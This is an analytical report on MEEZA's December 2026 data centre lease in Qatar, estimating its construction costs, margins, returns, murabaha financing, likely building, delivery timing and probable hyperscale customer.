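Building 3.6 MW probably costs MEEZA between QAR 131 million and QAR 177 million, or 30 to 40% of the QAR 444 million that the customer will pay. MEEZA has not announced a construction budget for the December lease, so the range comes from two figures, not specific to that lease, that its executives gave investors in 2026. MEEZA borrows about nine-tenths of the cost of its new data centres, so its profit also depends on what the bank charges.

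### Construction cost per megawatt

In February 2026, MEEZA's chief executive, Al-Ghaithani, told an investor that the company was spending "$10 million plus/minus" per megawatt on its expansion. In July, its chief financial officer, Corby, gave a figure of $13 million to $13.5 million for the newly finished 4 MW extension of M-VAULT 4.

Corby's figure is more reliable because it is for a completed project. It implies a total of QAR 189 to 197 million, which is consistent with the QAR 173 million that MEEZA spent on the extension in 2025. Al-Ghaithani gave a rough average for several buildings, most of which MEEZA had barely started or not started.

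The extension may also have been unusually expensive. Al-Ghaithani called it difficult because MEEZA had to integrate the new equipment with all the original site's systems. A new building avoids that work, and a large one spreads the cost of items such as the control room and perimeter security over more megawatts. Corby told investors that a data centre's size affects its cost per megawatt.

MEEZA plans to spend QAR 2 billion on growing from 14 MW to 62 MW, which is QAR 41.7 million, or $11.4 million, per added megawatt. If the QAR 2 billion leaves out the money already spent on the extension in 2025, the average is about $12.4 million. Al-Ghaithani's $10 million therefore looks a little low even for MEEZA's own plan.

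### The Elegancia contract

In September 2026 MEEZA hired Elegancia Contracting and Industries to build a new data centre for more than QAR 500 million, according to Gulf Times' *MEEZA awards construction contract for new Data Center to Elegancia* (2026). Elegancia belongs to the Qatari group Estithmar Holding, which lists M-VAULT 1 and M-VAULT 2 among its earlier projects.

The building is almost certainly the 16 MW M-VAULT 7, although the announcement did not name it. The announcement mentioned Qatar Science & Technology Park, where MEEZA (2026) planned to start building M-VAULT 7 later in the year. In July the company was evaluating bids and expected to choose a contractor in August. The other two candidates fit poorly. M-VAULT 6 is in Um Garn, outside Doha, and already had its foundations. M-VAULT 8 is in the park, but it is only 4 MW and MEEZA expected to finish it by the end of 2026.

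Elegancia has a turnkey contract, which makes one contractor responsible for the whole job until it hands over a working building. Estithmar's own announcement, which Gulf Times published the same day, lists the work:

- preparing the site and constructing the building
- mechanical and electrical systems
- communications, security and fire protection
- control and monitoring systems
- testing, commissioning and handover

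The list appears to cover the generators, power equipment and cooling. It does not include land, the design work MEEZA completed before inviting bids, or grid connection charges.

If the contract covers all 16 MW, it costs at least QAR 31 million, or $8.6 million, per megawatt. This is compatible with Al-Ghaithani's figure of $10 million per megawatt, at which the whole building would cost QAR 582 million, leaving about QAR 80 million for everything outside the contract.

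The contract has two phases, and neither company disclosed how many megawatts each will deliver. If Elegancia were equipping only 8 MW, the cost would be at least $17 million per megawatt, well above any of MEEZA's other figures. More likely, the two phases together complete the building, although MEEZA could still have to buy some equipment later.

The estimates give the following costs for 3.6 MW:

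| Basis | Cost per MW | Cost of 3.6 MW | Share of the QAR 444 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegancia contract, if it covers 16 MW | Over $8.6 million | Over QAR 112 million | Over 25% |
| Chief executive's average | About $10 million | QAR 131 million | 30% |
| QAR 2 billion for 48 MW | $11.4 million | QAR 150 million | 34% |
| Finished M-VAULT 4 extension | $13–13.5 million | QAR 170–177 million | 38–40% |

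The lower figures fit better if the customer's rooms are in a large new building, and the higher ones if MEEZA has to add to a working site. The M-VAULT 4 extension cost more than half of the roughly QAR 350 million that its tenant agreed to pay. The December lease looks better partly because it probably lasts longer.

### Gross profit on the lease

Besides construction, MEEZA has to pay for staff, maintenance and electricity. In July 2026 Corby said that MEEZA's guidance for its data centre gross margin had always been 35 to 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. At that margin, the QAR 444 million lease would produce a gross profit of QAR 155 to 178 million over its term.

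MEEZA's gross margin may already account for depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a building and its equipment over the years they are used. If it doesn't, subtracting QAR 131 to 177 million for construction from that profit would leave anything from a QAR 47 million profit to a QAR 22 million loss. If it does, subtracting construction would count the same cost twice.

MEEZA's 2025 results strongly suggest that its gross margin is calculated after depreciation. Its gross profit was QAR 124.7 million, while its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) were QAR 127.9 million. EBITDA would normally be lower than gross profit because it also deducts overheads such as office staff. Stock Analysis' *MEEZA QSTP LLC (Public) Income Statement* (2025) puts those overheads at about QAR 45 million in 2024. If they were similar in 2025, MEEZA must have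 deducted roughly QAR 48 million of depreciation in calculating its gross profit.

Corby's explanation of the margin supports this reading. He cited the lower construction cost of MEEZA's newer buildings when he predicted data centre margins above 35%. Construction cost would affect the margin only if depreciation were deducted in calculating it.

The 35 to 40% range is an average for all of MEEZA's data centre customers, and the margin on this lease could be outside it. MEEZA's data centre margin was 39.7% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 37.1%, excluding one-off items and the less profitable work of fitting out rooms for hyperscalers.

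Passing the cost of electricity on to customers lowers MEEZA's gross margin as a percentage. If the QAR 444 million excludes electricity, applying a margin of 35–40% to it understates the gross profit. For example, adding QAR 66 million of electricity over 15 years would raise total revenue to QAR 510 million and the estimated gross profit to QAR 179–204 million.

### The target return

A total profit does not show whether a project is a good investment, because MEEZA pays for construction at the start and collects rent over many years. Companies therefore calculate an internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly rate that the project earns on the money invested in it. It is the value of *r* that makes the two sides of this equation equal:

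construction cost = cash in year 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) + cash in year 2 ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + cash in the last year ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ

"Cash" is rent minus running costs, and *n* is the lease term in years. In February 2026 Corby told investors that the target IRR for MEEZA's data centres was around 10 to 12%.

If MEEZA spends QAR 131 million on construction and receives QAR 18.2 million a year for 15 years after running costs, its return would be 11%, the middle of the target range. Rent would average QAR 29.6 million a year over that period, so MEEZA could spend QAR 11.4 million a year on running the site and still reach 11%.

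The gross margin suggests that QAR 18.2 million is realistic. A margin of 35 to 40% on the yearly rent is QAR 10.4 to 11.8 million. Depreciation is not a cash payment, so it must be added back. If MEEZA spread the QAR 131 million evenly over the lease, depreciation would be QAR 8.7 million a year, and the yearly cash would be QAR 19.1 to 20.6 million before overheads.

Changes to the cost or timing would have a large effect on the return:

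| Case | Return |
|---|---|
| QAR 131 million cost, 15 years of rent | 11% |
| The same, but all the rent arrives a year later | 9.4% |
| The customer leaves after ten years and nobody replaces it | 6.5% |
| Construction costs QAR 177 million | 6% |

A delay reduces MEEZA's return even though it eventually collects the same rent, because the money spent on construction earns nothing in the meantime. MEEZA could also owe the customer compensation for late delivery. It handed over its most recent project, the M-VAULT 4 extension, nine months before the contractual deadline.

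The ten-year case assumes that the yearly rent stays the same and that the empty rooms are worth nothing afterwards. MEEZA could probably find another tenant, although it might have to replace old cooling and power equipment first.

If the customer paid the full QAR 444 million over only ten years, the rent would average QAR 44.4 million a year. With the same running costs, MEEZA would earn a return of about 22%, roughly twice its target. Such a high return is another reason to think that the lease is longer than ten years, but a weak one, since MEEZA may have negotiated a very good price.

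Corby's target is ambiguous. An investor asked for the return both with and without borrowing, and Corby answered 10 to 12%, "including obviously debt". He could have meant the return on all the money invested, including the bank's, which is the meaning used in the examples above. He could also have meant the return on MEEZA's own money after it has repaid the bank.

The 11% target more likely refers to the return on the entire investment than to the return on MEEZA's own contribution. If MEEZA borrows 90% of the construction cost at an assumed 5% a year, the whole project could earn less than 6% and still return 11% on the 10% MEEZA puts in. That would leave little room for a delay or a cost overrun. MEEZA also said in February that it expected its return on capital employed, then 8%, to rise as it built more data centres. New projects earning less than 6% would be unlikely to raise it.

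### How commodity murabaha works

MEEZA finances its data centres through commodity murabaha, a form of borrowing that complies with Islamic law. Sharia prohibits interest on loans but allows a trader to sell goods at a profit and let the buyer pay later. If MEEZA needed QAR 100 million for a year, a typical transaction would work as follows:

1. The bank buys QAR 100 million of a commodity, often a metal, from a broker.
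2. The bank sells the metal to MEEZA for QAR 105 million, payable in a year.
3. MEEZA immediately sells the metal to another broker for QAR 100 million in cash.
4. MEEZA spends the cash on construction and pays the bank QAR 105 million when it is due.

The metal usually stays in its warehouse, and the bank often arranges the sale in step 3 for the customer. The QAR 5 million is the bank's profit on a sale, but for MEEZA it has the same financial effect as 5% interest. Some Islamic scholars object to the arrangement for this reason.

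For a loan lasting many years, the bank and the customer can repeat the trade regularly, with a new mark-up each time. MEEZA's financing seems to work this way. Corby said a half-point fall in interest rates during 2025 had helped reduce the company's finance costs, which would not have happened if the bank had fixed its mark-up for the whole term. If so, MEEZA would also pay more if rates rose. The inflation clause in its October 2025 lease could offset part of the increase in finance costs, but inflation and interest rates do not always move together.

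### The Dukhan Bank facilities

MEEZA's main lender, the Qatari Islamic bank Dukhan Bank, agreed to provide QAR 800 million in 2025 and another QAR 1.6 billion in 2026. Telecompaper's *Meeza obtains QAR 2 bln more funding to boost data centre capacity* rounds the second amount up in its headline but gives the correct figure in the text. The money is for M-VAULTs 6, 7 and 8, which together will add about 44 MW.

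Each facility lets MEEZA borrow as it needs money, up to a limit. MEEZA said the second facility has similar terms to the first but did not announce its rate or repayment period. Corby told investors that the company's financing was "very well priced", at or below a benchmark that appears to be Qatar Central Bank's lending rate.

The two facilities add up to QAR 2.4 billion, but in July 2026 Al-Ghaithani said that the new one took MEEZA's project funding to QAR 2.7 billion. He was most likely including MEEZA's own contribution, since Corby said on the same call that MEEZA was paying for 10% of the expansion from its own cash. If QAR 2.4 billion is the other 90%, the total is QAR 2.67 billion.

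Al-Ghaithani could instead have added MEEZA's existing debt, which was QAR 309 million at the end of June and would also bring the total to QAR 2.7 billion. But some of that debt probably came from the 2025 facility, in which case the sum would count that part twice.

Either total is well above the QAR 2 billion that MEEZA expected to invest. At $10 million per megawatt, 44 MW would cost only QAR 1.6 billion. The extra money could cover overruns, bank charges during construction or a later phase of M-VAULT 6, which MEEZA eventually wants to expand from 24 MW to 44 MW. Dividing the facilities by 44 MW would therefore overstate the construction cost per megawatt.

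If MEEZA borrows 90% of the cost of the December lease's capacity, the loan will be QAR 118 to 159 million. At an assumed 5% a year, repaid in equal instalments over 15 years, financing charges would total QAR 53 to 71 million. Overheads equalled about 12% of MEEZA's revenue in 2024, so they could take a similar amount if the lease carried its full share. Subtracting both from the gross profit leaves roughly QAR 30 to 70 million for shareholders over the whole lease. The figure could be higher, because one more large tenant adds little to head office costs.

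### Debt and dividends

MEEZA has only begun to use this borrowing capacity. At the end of 2025, its cash exceeded its debt by QAR 126 million. Six months later, it had QAR 140 million in cash and QAR 309 million in murabaha financing, or net debt of about QAR 170 million, according to its *Report on review of condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2026). Over those six months, it spent QAR 171.5 million on investment and about QAR 55 million on dividends, and customers paid more slowly during a regional conflict.

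MEEZA's debt will grow quickly. In July, Corby expected investment of more than QAR 400 million in 2026. If MEEZA eventually owed the full QAR 2.4 billion at once, its debt would be more than three times its June equity of QAR 761 million. At 5%, the bank's charges would be QAR 120 million a year, nearly as much as MEEZA's 2025 EBITDA. MEEZA can carry such a debt only if new tenants start paying as each building opens, so it is important to sign leases before or during construction.

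Despite the expansion, MEEZA plans to keep paying dividends. Al-Ghaithani called the dividend "an open discussion" in February 2026, but in July Corby said the company had assumed a payout of about 70% of profit in its long-range plan. The dividend for 2025 was QAR 55.2 million, or 83% of that year's QAR 66.5 million profit.

The plan looks affordable if customers pay on time. MEEZA's 10% share of a QAR 2 billion expansion is QAR 200 million, or QAR 50 million a year over four years. Paying out 70% of the 2025 profit as dividends would cost another QAR 47 million. MEEZA's operations generated QAR 150 million in cash that year, enough for both, although the company also has to repay its loans and maintain its older buildings.

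### The lease's effect on MEEZA's results

MEEZA made a profit of QAR 49.0 million for its shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of QAR 364.9 million. That was 16% more than the QAR 42.4 million reported for the same period a year earlier in MEEZA's *News and Press Releases* (2025). Most of the increase came in the third quarter, the first full quarter after the handover of the M-VAULT 4 extension, when profit rose to about QAR 19 million from QAR 14 million a year before. The purchase of Blackarrow also contributed, so the increase cannot all be attributed to a new lease.

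At the pace of those nine months, MEEZA's revenue is about QAR 487 million a year. The December lease would add 6% to that if it lasts 15 years, or 9% if it lasts ten. MEEZA wants revenue of more than QAR 1 billion by 2029 or 2030, with a net profit margin above 20%. That would mean a profit of at least QAR 200 million, three times its 2025 profit.

The new data centres can provide most of the extra revenue but probably not all of it. The 44 MW would bring in QAR 352 to 396 million a year when full, at the QAR 8 to 9 million per megawatt that MEEZA's older leases suggest. That would bring total revenue to QAR 840 to 880 million. MEEZA would need the rest from electricity charges, rent increases or its other businesses. It scheduled its first Capital Markets Day, an investor event on its strategy and outlook, for November 2026, so it may since have revised these targets.

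MEEZA's backlog has grown faster than its revenue. In November it signed another contract, worth more than QAR 100 million, to host a dedicated cloud region for a leading entity, according to The Peninsula's *MEEZA signs more than QR100 million sovereign cloud deal* (2026). This contract and the two hyperscale leases signed since July have probably raised the backlog from about QAR 3 billion to around QAR 4.3 billion, after subtracting the revenue earned in that time. The December lease is about a tenth of the backlog.

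The lease should affect MEEZA's share price much less than its headline value suggests. Stock Analysis' *MEEZA QSTP-LLC (Public) Statistics* valued the company at QAR 2.07 billion in early 2026, and QAR 444 million is 21% of that. But shareholders gain only if the project earns more than they could get elsewhere at similar risk. If they require 8% a year and the project earns 11%, the lease is worth about QAR 25 million to them today. That is QAR 0.04 a share, or a little over 1% of the early-2026 price. Investors who already expected MEEZA to fill its new buildings would have priced in some of this gain before the announcement.

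## Which building the capacity could come from, and when

The 3.6 MW will most likely come from M-VAULT 6 or M-VAULT 7, two large data centres that MEEZA is still building. Its older sites were full by mid-2026, and the smaller M-VAULT 8 had too little space left. If the capacity does come from M-VAULT 6 or 7, the customer will probably have to wait until about 2028 to use it. MEEZA has not confirmed the building or the date, so both are inferences, mainly from what its executives told investors in 2025 and 2026.

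### The plan for 62 MW

MEEZA had 18 MW in mid-2026 and plans to reach 62 MW with three new data centres:

| Building | Location | Planned capacity | Intended customers | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-VAULT 6 | Um Garn, outside Doha | 24 MW | Hyperscalers | Foundations almost complete in July |
| M-VAULT 7 | Qatar Science & Technology Park | 16 MW | Hyperscalers | Builder appointed in September |
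| M-VAULT 8 | Qatar Science & Technology Park | 4 MW | Other customers | On schedule in July to open by the end of the year |

The plan has grown. In September 2024 The Peninsula reported a target of 50 MW for MEEZA. By late 2025 the buildings MEEZA described to investors added up to 56 MW, including 14 MW at M-VAULT 7. The company then redesigned M-VAULT 7 to hold another 2 MW and added M-VAULT 8.

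The 62 MW includes only the first 24 MW of M-VAULT 6. If MEEZA later expanded that building to 44 MW, the company's total would be 82 MW.

MEEZA describes its 62 MW target sometimes as tripling its capacity and sometimes as quadrupling it, because the starting point differs. In February 2026, when MEEZA had 14 MW, its chairman said the company would quadruple its capacity over four years. The target was then 4.4 times its capacity. By July, the M-VAULT 4 extension had raised capacity to 18 MW, which reduced the multiple to 3.4. The September announcement of the 8 MW lease again used "quadruple", although quadrupling MEEZA's capacity would by then have required 72 MW. MEEZA was repeating its earlier statements, so the word doesn't indicate a larger plan.

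### Why an existing building or M-VAULT 8 is unlikely

In October 2025 MEEZA reported that its data centres were 97% full, which would have left about 0.4 MW free. By February 2026 customers had taken that too, according to Corby. A hyperscaler had also leased the whole 4 MW extension of M-VAULT 4, so no space was left when the extension opened in June. The "18 MW at full occupancy" that MEEZA (2026) reported in July therefore almost certainly meant that tenants had taken all 18 MW.

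An existing site could still free up 3.6 MW, but only if one very large tenant or several smaller ones left. M-VAULT 2 and M-VAULT 3 also appear to have low power limits per rack, which would make them a poor choice for a customer planning to run AI.

MEEZA found space for Qai's GPUs in October 2026. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) quoted Qai's chief operating officer as saying capacity at MEEZA would let Qai start serving businesses quickly. MEEZA may have had some room in an older building after all, or it may plan to use M-VAULT 8. Neither company disclosed how much power the GPUs need, but they described the project as an initial deployment. Two of NVIDIA's newest racks need less than 0.5 MW, so MEEZA could have room for Qai without having room for a customer that needs 3.6 MW.

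M-VAULT 8 is the only new building that MEEZA expected to open in 2026, so it would suit a customer that needs capacity soon. But in July Corby told investors that it was not for hyperscalers and that MEEZA had already sold 1.6 MW of it. That left 2.4 MW, a third less than the December customer needs.

MEEZA would have to expand M-VAULT 8 to 5.2 MW to fit both customers. It did add capacity to M-VAULT 7, but that building was still being designed, whereas M-VAULT 8 was due to open within months. Alternatively, MEEZA could have moved the 1.6 MW customer elsewhere or split the December lease between two sites. Technical Review Middle East mentioned a "dedicated hosting facility", which sounds more like a single site.

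### M-VAULT 6 or M-VAULT 7

The two remaining buildings, M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7, are for hyperscalers. In July Corby said MEEZA had sold 6 MW of M-VAULT 6, was in the final stages of selling another 8 MW there, and was "very close" to signing a contract for the initial 8 MW of M-VAULT 7.

Two 8 MW leases should have followed, but MEEZA announced only one, in September, and did not name the building. The December lease could be a smaller version of the second 8 MW lease. If so, the customer took 4.4 MW less than MEEZA had expected and may take the rest later. The December lease could also be a separate deal, with the second 8 MW lease still under negotiation.

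There is enough room for the December customer in either building:

| If the September lease is in | Left at M-VAULT 6 before December | Left at M-VAULT 7 before December |
|---|---|---|
| M-VAULT 6 | 10 MW | 16 MW |
| M-VAULT 7 | 18 MW | 8 MW |

MEEZA's wording is one clue that the September lease is in M-VAULT 6, which would make M-VAULT 7 the more likely site for the December one. In the September release, MEEZA described a "new Data Centre campus", the same phrase it used in October 2025 for a lease that Corby later placed in M-VAULT 6. In its February 2026 results, it also called M-VAULT 6 a campus but M-VAULT 7 a "facility". However, MEEZA reuses much of its wording from one announcement to the next, so it may not have chosen the word "campus" carefully.

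The timing suggests the opposite. In February Al-Ghaithani said that MEEZA was negotiating to sell all of M-VAULT 7 but had no commitment from the client yet. The company signed the 8 MW lease on 7 September and announced the Elegancia construction contract, almost certainly for M-VAULT 7, 17 days later. MEEZA may have waited for a tenant before committing to the building. But it had already planned to choose a builder in August, so the timing could be a coincidence.

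Neither clue is strong enough to choose between the buildings. MEEZA's investor presentations could settle the question, because they include a chart of its planned capacity. After the October 2025 lease, Corby pointed out the new 6 MW commitment in the M-VAULT 6 part of the chart, and an updated chart could show the September and December leases in the same way. The slides from the Capital Markets Day scheduled for November 2026 may show which building the September lease is in. The December lease could appear in the full-year results presentation, which MEEZA would normally give in February 2027, after signing that lease.

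### How much of the new capacity MEEZA has sold

Assuming that the September and December leases are both in the new buildings, MEEZA has sold a little under half of the 44 MW:

| Date | Sold | Share of 44 MW | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 7.6 MW | 17% | 36.4 MW |
| After the September lease | 15.6 MW | 35% | 28.4 MW |
| After the December lease | 19.2 MW | 44% | 24.8 MW |

If the December lease is in an older building, the total stays at 15.6 MW. The total could also be higher than 19.2 MW, because the table leaves out Qai's GPUs and the dedicated cloud region that MEEZA agreed in November to host. The company did not publish the power or location of either. The table also leaves out any small sales at M-VAULT 8 since July. If MEEZA has signed the other 8 MW lease without announcing it, the total would be 27.2 MW, or 62%.

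Nearly all the unsold space is in the two hyperscale buildings. M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7 will have 40 MW between them, of which hyperscalers have leased 17.6 MW if the December lease is in one of them. MEEZA needs customers for the other 22.4 MW, or about six more leases of this size.

MEEZA still has time to find customers. It leased the M-VAULT 4 extension about 11 months before handing it over, according to the dates in its releases, and Zawya published its announcement while the extension was still under construction. Al-Ghaithani said he was optimistic about filling M-VAULT 7 within three years, and Corby expected M-VAULT 8 to fill one or two years after opening. Smaller customers are more likely to rent a few racks at a time, so a building for them would normally fill more gradually.

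### When the new buildings should be ready

MEEZA has given conflicting dates for the first 6 MW of M-VAULT 6, which it leased in October 2025:

| When MEEZA gave the date | Source within MEEZA | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Corby | Revenue from the second quarter of 2027 |
| February 2026 | Results release | Operational by the end of 2027 |
| February 2026 | Al-Ghaithani | Early in the first half of 2027 |
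| February 2026 | Corby | In use from the fourth quarter of 2027 |

The end of 2027 is the most credible date. Al-Ghaithani gave the earlier date on the same call where Corby gave the later one, and he may have been using the old schedule. In July he too said M-VAULT 6 should be finished in the fourth quarter of 2027. The expected date of first revenue has therefore probably slipped about six months since late 2025.

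He did not make clear whether all 24 MW would be ready by then or only the first part. This matters if the December lease is in M-VAULT 6, because the October 2025 customer has already leased the first 6 MW. If MEEZA equips the building in stages, the new customer would probably have to wait for a later stage, in 2028 or after.

M-VAULT 7 is likely to take longer. In February Al-Ghaithani expected MEEZA to finish it by the end of 2027, but also said its capacity would come in stages over three to four years. Both could be true if the building is complete in 2027 and MEEZA adds equipment as customers need it. However, a September 2026 contract leaves only 15 months to meet the 2027 date. MEEZA is allowing about two years from the start of work on M-VAULT 6 to its first 6 MW. At that pace, the first customers would move into M-VAULT 7 in the second half of 2028.

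The schedule for the full 62 MW has also moved slightly. In July an investor noticed that some capacity had shifted from 2028 to 2029. Corby said it would arrive a quarter later but more of it would be available from the first day. According to the transcript, he was talking about M-VAULT 4, but that site was already complete and the 62 MW plan doesn't extend it further, so he probably meant one of the new buildings. MEEZA also said in July that it aimed to pass 60 MW within three years, or by mid-2029.

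These dates suggest that "operational" capacity in the December announcement means the capacity the customer will eventually receive, because MEEZA had no known 3.6 MW block ready for a new customer that month.

### How MEEZA delivered the M-VAULT 4 extension

The M-VAULT 4 extension is the best guide to what happens between signing a lease and collecting rent. MEEZA announced the 4 MW project in early 2025 and leased it to a hyperscaler that July.

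By late October the extension was 84% complete. MEEZA had installed all the data centre modules, and Corby showed investors photographs of the chillers, generators and bus ducts, which are enclosed metal bars that carry large currents. The remaining 16% took nearly eight months and was mostly testing and commissioning. Engineers normally test each machine separately, then run them all together with electric heaters in place of servers, and cut the power to check that the batteries and generators take over.

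By late February 2026 the site was fully energised, meaning its electrical systems were live, and the customer was inspecting it. Al-Ghaithani called the inspection "lengthy and complex" because a hyperscaler's standards are very high. Such strictness makes sense because faults are much easier to fix before the customer installs its computers. He expected the handover within two to three months, but it took nearly four.

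The last step was signing the ready for service (RFS) certificate, after which MEEZA handed over the extension on 21 June 2026. MEEZA (2026) counted more than 871,000 working hours on the project without a lost-time injury. That is roughly a year's work for 420 people, on an extension only slightly larger than the December lease.

The handover was nine months ahead of the contractual deadline, which must have been around March 2027. But it missed MEEZA's own target, since Corby said in late 2025 that managers were trying to finish in the first quarter of 2026. MEEZA had given itself about 20 months from signing the lease and used 11, so the early handover reflects a generous deadline as well as quick work.

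The December contract may have a similar allowance. If MEEZA is aiming for early 2028 and has a nine-month allowance, it could hand over the 3.6 MW as late as the end of that year without breaching the lease. If M-VAULT 6 needs the same four months between energising and handover, its electrical systems have to be live by about the end of August 2027 for the first customer to move in that year.

After the handover, the December customer will have to install and test its own servers and network before it can sell cloud services from the site. MEEZA can start charging rent before then.

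## Who the customer may be and how much of the demand is AI

The customer is probably one of the hyperscalers that already rent from MEEZA, but the public evidence is too weak to identify which one. The share of the 3.6 MW that will run AI is also unknown. A lease of this size best suits a cloud company that runs mostly ordinary servers, and some AI hardware, for customers in Qatar.

### How MEEZA describes its customers

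MEEZA describes the customers in its last three hyperscale leases in almost the same words. In October 2025 it leased 6 MW to a company "among the fastest-growing Cloud Service providers in the world". It called the September 2026 tenant "one of the world's fastest-growing Cloud Service providers", and Technical Review Middle East used that phrase for the December customer.

The same company may have signed all three leases, but the phrase could also be standard wording. Al-Ghaithani's comments on the October 2025 and December 2026 leases are also nearly identical. Both times, he called the deal evidence of MEEZA's "pivotal role" in Qatar's digital transformation.

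The July 2025 lease is a reason not to rely on MEEZA's wording to identify the customer. In the announcement published by Zawya, MEEZA called that tenant a "global technology leader". MCIT later linked expansions of 4 MW and 6 MW to Microsoft's Azure, and those are the sizes of the July and October 2025 leases. If both leases are for Azure, MEEZA described one customer in two different ways within about three months, and it could just as easily use the same description for different customers.

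Technical Review Middle East also described a "continued partnership", which suggests that the customer was already renting from MEEZA. This may be the magazine's own interpretation, but it fits what MEEZA told investors in November 2023. Its chief commercial officer, Fadi Nasser, said then that existing clients were discussing at least 40 MW of new capacity for delivery between 2025 and 2028 (MEEZA, 2023).

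Even if the lease is with an existing customer, there are several candidates. In July 2026 Corby told investors he thought MEEZA had four hyperscalers. Nasser had listed social media companies among MEEZA's large tenants, so some of the four may not sell cloud services.

### Cloud companies with a presence in Qatar

Microsoft and Google each have a cloud region in Qatar, meaning a group of data centres from which they sell their services. Microsoft's opened in August 2022, according to MCIT (2022), and Google's opened in Doha in 2023. Amazon's Gulf regions are in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

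Microsoft is publicly known to use MEEZA's buildings. Gulf Times' *MEEZA announces launch of 4th M VAULT 4* reported in 2021 that M-VAULT 4 hosted a Microsoft data centre, and Qatar's communications minister called the building a milestone for the Azure region. MEEZA's September 2024 deal added 1 MW at M-VAULT 4, and Tech Africa News (2024) linked the deal to hosting a cloud region.

None of this identifies the December customer. MEEZA has other hyperscale tenants, and a company with a Qatari region can rent from MEEZA's competitors or build its own data centres. The customer may not have a region in Qatar yet. Microsoft's region was still months from opening when MEEZA inaugurated M-VAULT 4, although the government had approved it in January 2019, according to Data Center Dynamics. A company planning to enter Qatar in 2028 could sign a lease now and announce its region later.

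The agreement between the ministry and MEEZA is the strongest evidence linking particular leases to Microsoft, but it covers only the 4 MW and 6 MW expansions. Linking the December lease to Microsoft requires assuming that the same company signed all the later leases, and only MEEZA's wording supports that assumption.

A government notice could eventually reveal who the December customer is. The ministry published its Azure agreement about five weeks after MEEZA announced the 6 MW lease. Nasser said the government or the communications ministry always checks contracts with hyperscalers, so officials probably know the customer's identity.

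### The risk of relying on one tenant

Hyperscalers made up 55 to 60% of the client mix in MEEZA's data centres in July 2026, and Corby said one company accounted for most of that share. If he was measuring capacity, hyperscalers had about 10 to 11 MW of the 18 MW, and the largest had more than 5 MW. A single tenant occupying all 8 MW of M-VAULT 4 would fit his description.

The hyperscalers' share will grow, because M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7 are both for them. Once MEEZA has filled all 62 MW, hyperscalers will have about 80% of the capacity. At the rents estimated from MEEZA's older leases, they would provide about half of MEEZA's total revenue, compared with perhaps a fifth today.

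If one company signed the October 2025, September 2026 and December 2026 leases, it has committed at least QAR 2.19 billion for 17.6 MW. That would be about half of MEEZA's estimated backlog of QAR 4.3 billion, so the backlog would depend heavily on that company's plans for Qatar.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, is a more extreme example. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024 and another customer 15%, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave put its reliance on a few customers at the top of its list of risks when it prepared to go public.

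The bigger risk for MEEZA is that a large cloud company will use its size to negotiate better terms, rather than fail to pay. A tenant looking for another 8 MW can ask for a lower rent and threaten to go to a competitor. A 5% discount on 17.6 MW would cost MEEZA QAR 7 to 8 million a year, more than a tenth of its 2025 profit. MEEZA is also borrowing to construct buildings it has not yet filled, which makes it harder to refuse a large customer.

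The expense and difficulty of moving limit the tenant's bargaining power. The tenant would have to install equipment elsewhere, copy its customers' data and switch their services over without interruption. The contract also protects MEEZA during the lease, although the penalty for leaving early is unknown.

The greater risk therefore comes at renewal. Nasser said that MEEZA's data centre contracts usually run for 10, 12 or 15 years, with options to renew for five years and then another five. If the three leases start in 2027 and 2028 and last 15 years, they will all come up for renewal in 2042 and 2043. If a single tenant held all 17.6 MW and left, MEEZA would lose QAR 141 to 158 million in yearly rent at today's estimated rates and would have to fill several large blocks of ageing space at about the same time.

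A successful hyperscaler can also take business from MEEZA's managed services. According to MEEZA, Corby told investors in February 2026 that the growth of hyperscalers in Qatar would put pressure on that business, where he expected a gross margin of around 25%. A Qatari company that moves its systems to a hyperscaler's cloud may no longer pay MEEZA to run them, even if they still run on servers in a MEEZA building.

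### How much the AI label means

Technical Review Middle East reported that the December lease was for "cloud computing and AI workloads". But in February 2026, when an analyst asked whether customers wanted MEEZA's new capacity specifically for AI, Al-Ghaithani said demand was still "traditional". He called the expansion "conventional and normal services" and said he expected Qai to dominate AI services in Qatar.

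Demand could have changed in the ten months between that call and the December lease, but the label is not evidence that it did. MEEZA had already used the label for the October 2025 lease, four months before Al-Ghaithani called demand traditional. AI was also among the uses listed for M-VAULT 4 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

MEEZA's buildings could house AI hardware. Estithmar called the company's new data centre "AI-ready" in the Elegancia construction announcement carried by The Peninsula, and M-VAULT 6 can switch to liquid cooling. But a tenant can also fill an AI-ready room with ordinary servers, so the buildings don't show how much of the demand is AI.

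The December lease is worth QAR 123 million per megawatt, about the same as the October 2025 lease, so there is no sign of a premium for AI. This is only weak evidence against AI use, because MEEZA charges for power regardless of what equipment the customer runs.

Still, "traditional" cloud services now include some AI. MCIT's *Ministry of Communications and Information Technology Signs Partnership Initiative with Microsoft* describes a plan to offer OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Qatari region, using new GPUs and processing data locally. Al-Ghaithani may have meant that nobody was asking for a building devoted to AI, in which case a cloud company could still install a few racks of GPUs.

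MCIT (2024) reports that 43 of the 143 government and semi-government bodies that had moved to Azure by June 2024, or 30%, used Azure's data analytics and AI services. This is a rough measure of AI use because it includes analytics that may not need GPUs, and AI use has grown quickly since then. The share of customers is also a poor guide to electricity use, because one heavy AI user can consume more power than dozens of ordinary ones.

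### Which uses suit 3.6 MW

Cloud hosting, training AI models and serving them place different demands on a data centre. Training means creating or improving a model, while serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

| Use | Typical power per rack | Best location | Useful scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | 5–15 kW | Near users, or wherever their data has to stay | A few megawatts can serve a small country |
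| Serving AI models | 10 kW to over 200 kW, depending on the hardware | Flexible, unless data has to stay in the country | One rack or more |
| Training AI models | 50 kW to over 200 kW | Wherever power and chips are available | A few megawatts for smaller models, hundreds for the largest |

Ordinary cloud software benefits most from being close to its users. Frankfurt is about 4,600 km from Doha, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip takes at least 46 milliseconds. Real cables are longer, which adds delay. A program in Doha that made 20 requests, one after another, to a database in Frankfurt would wait nearly a second.

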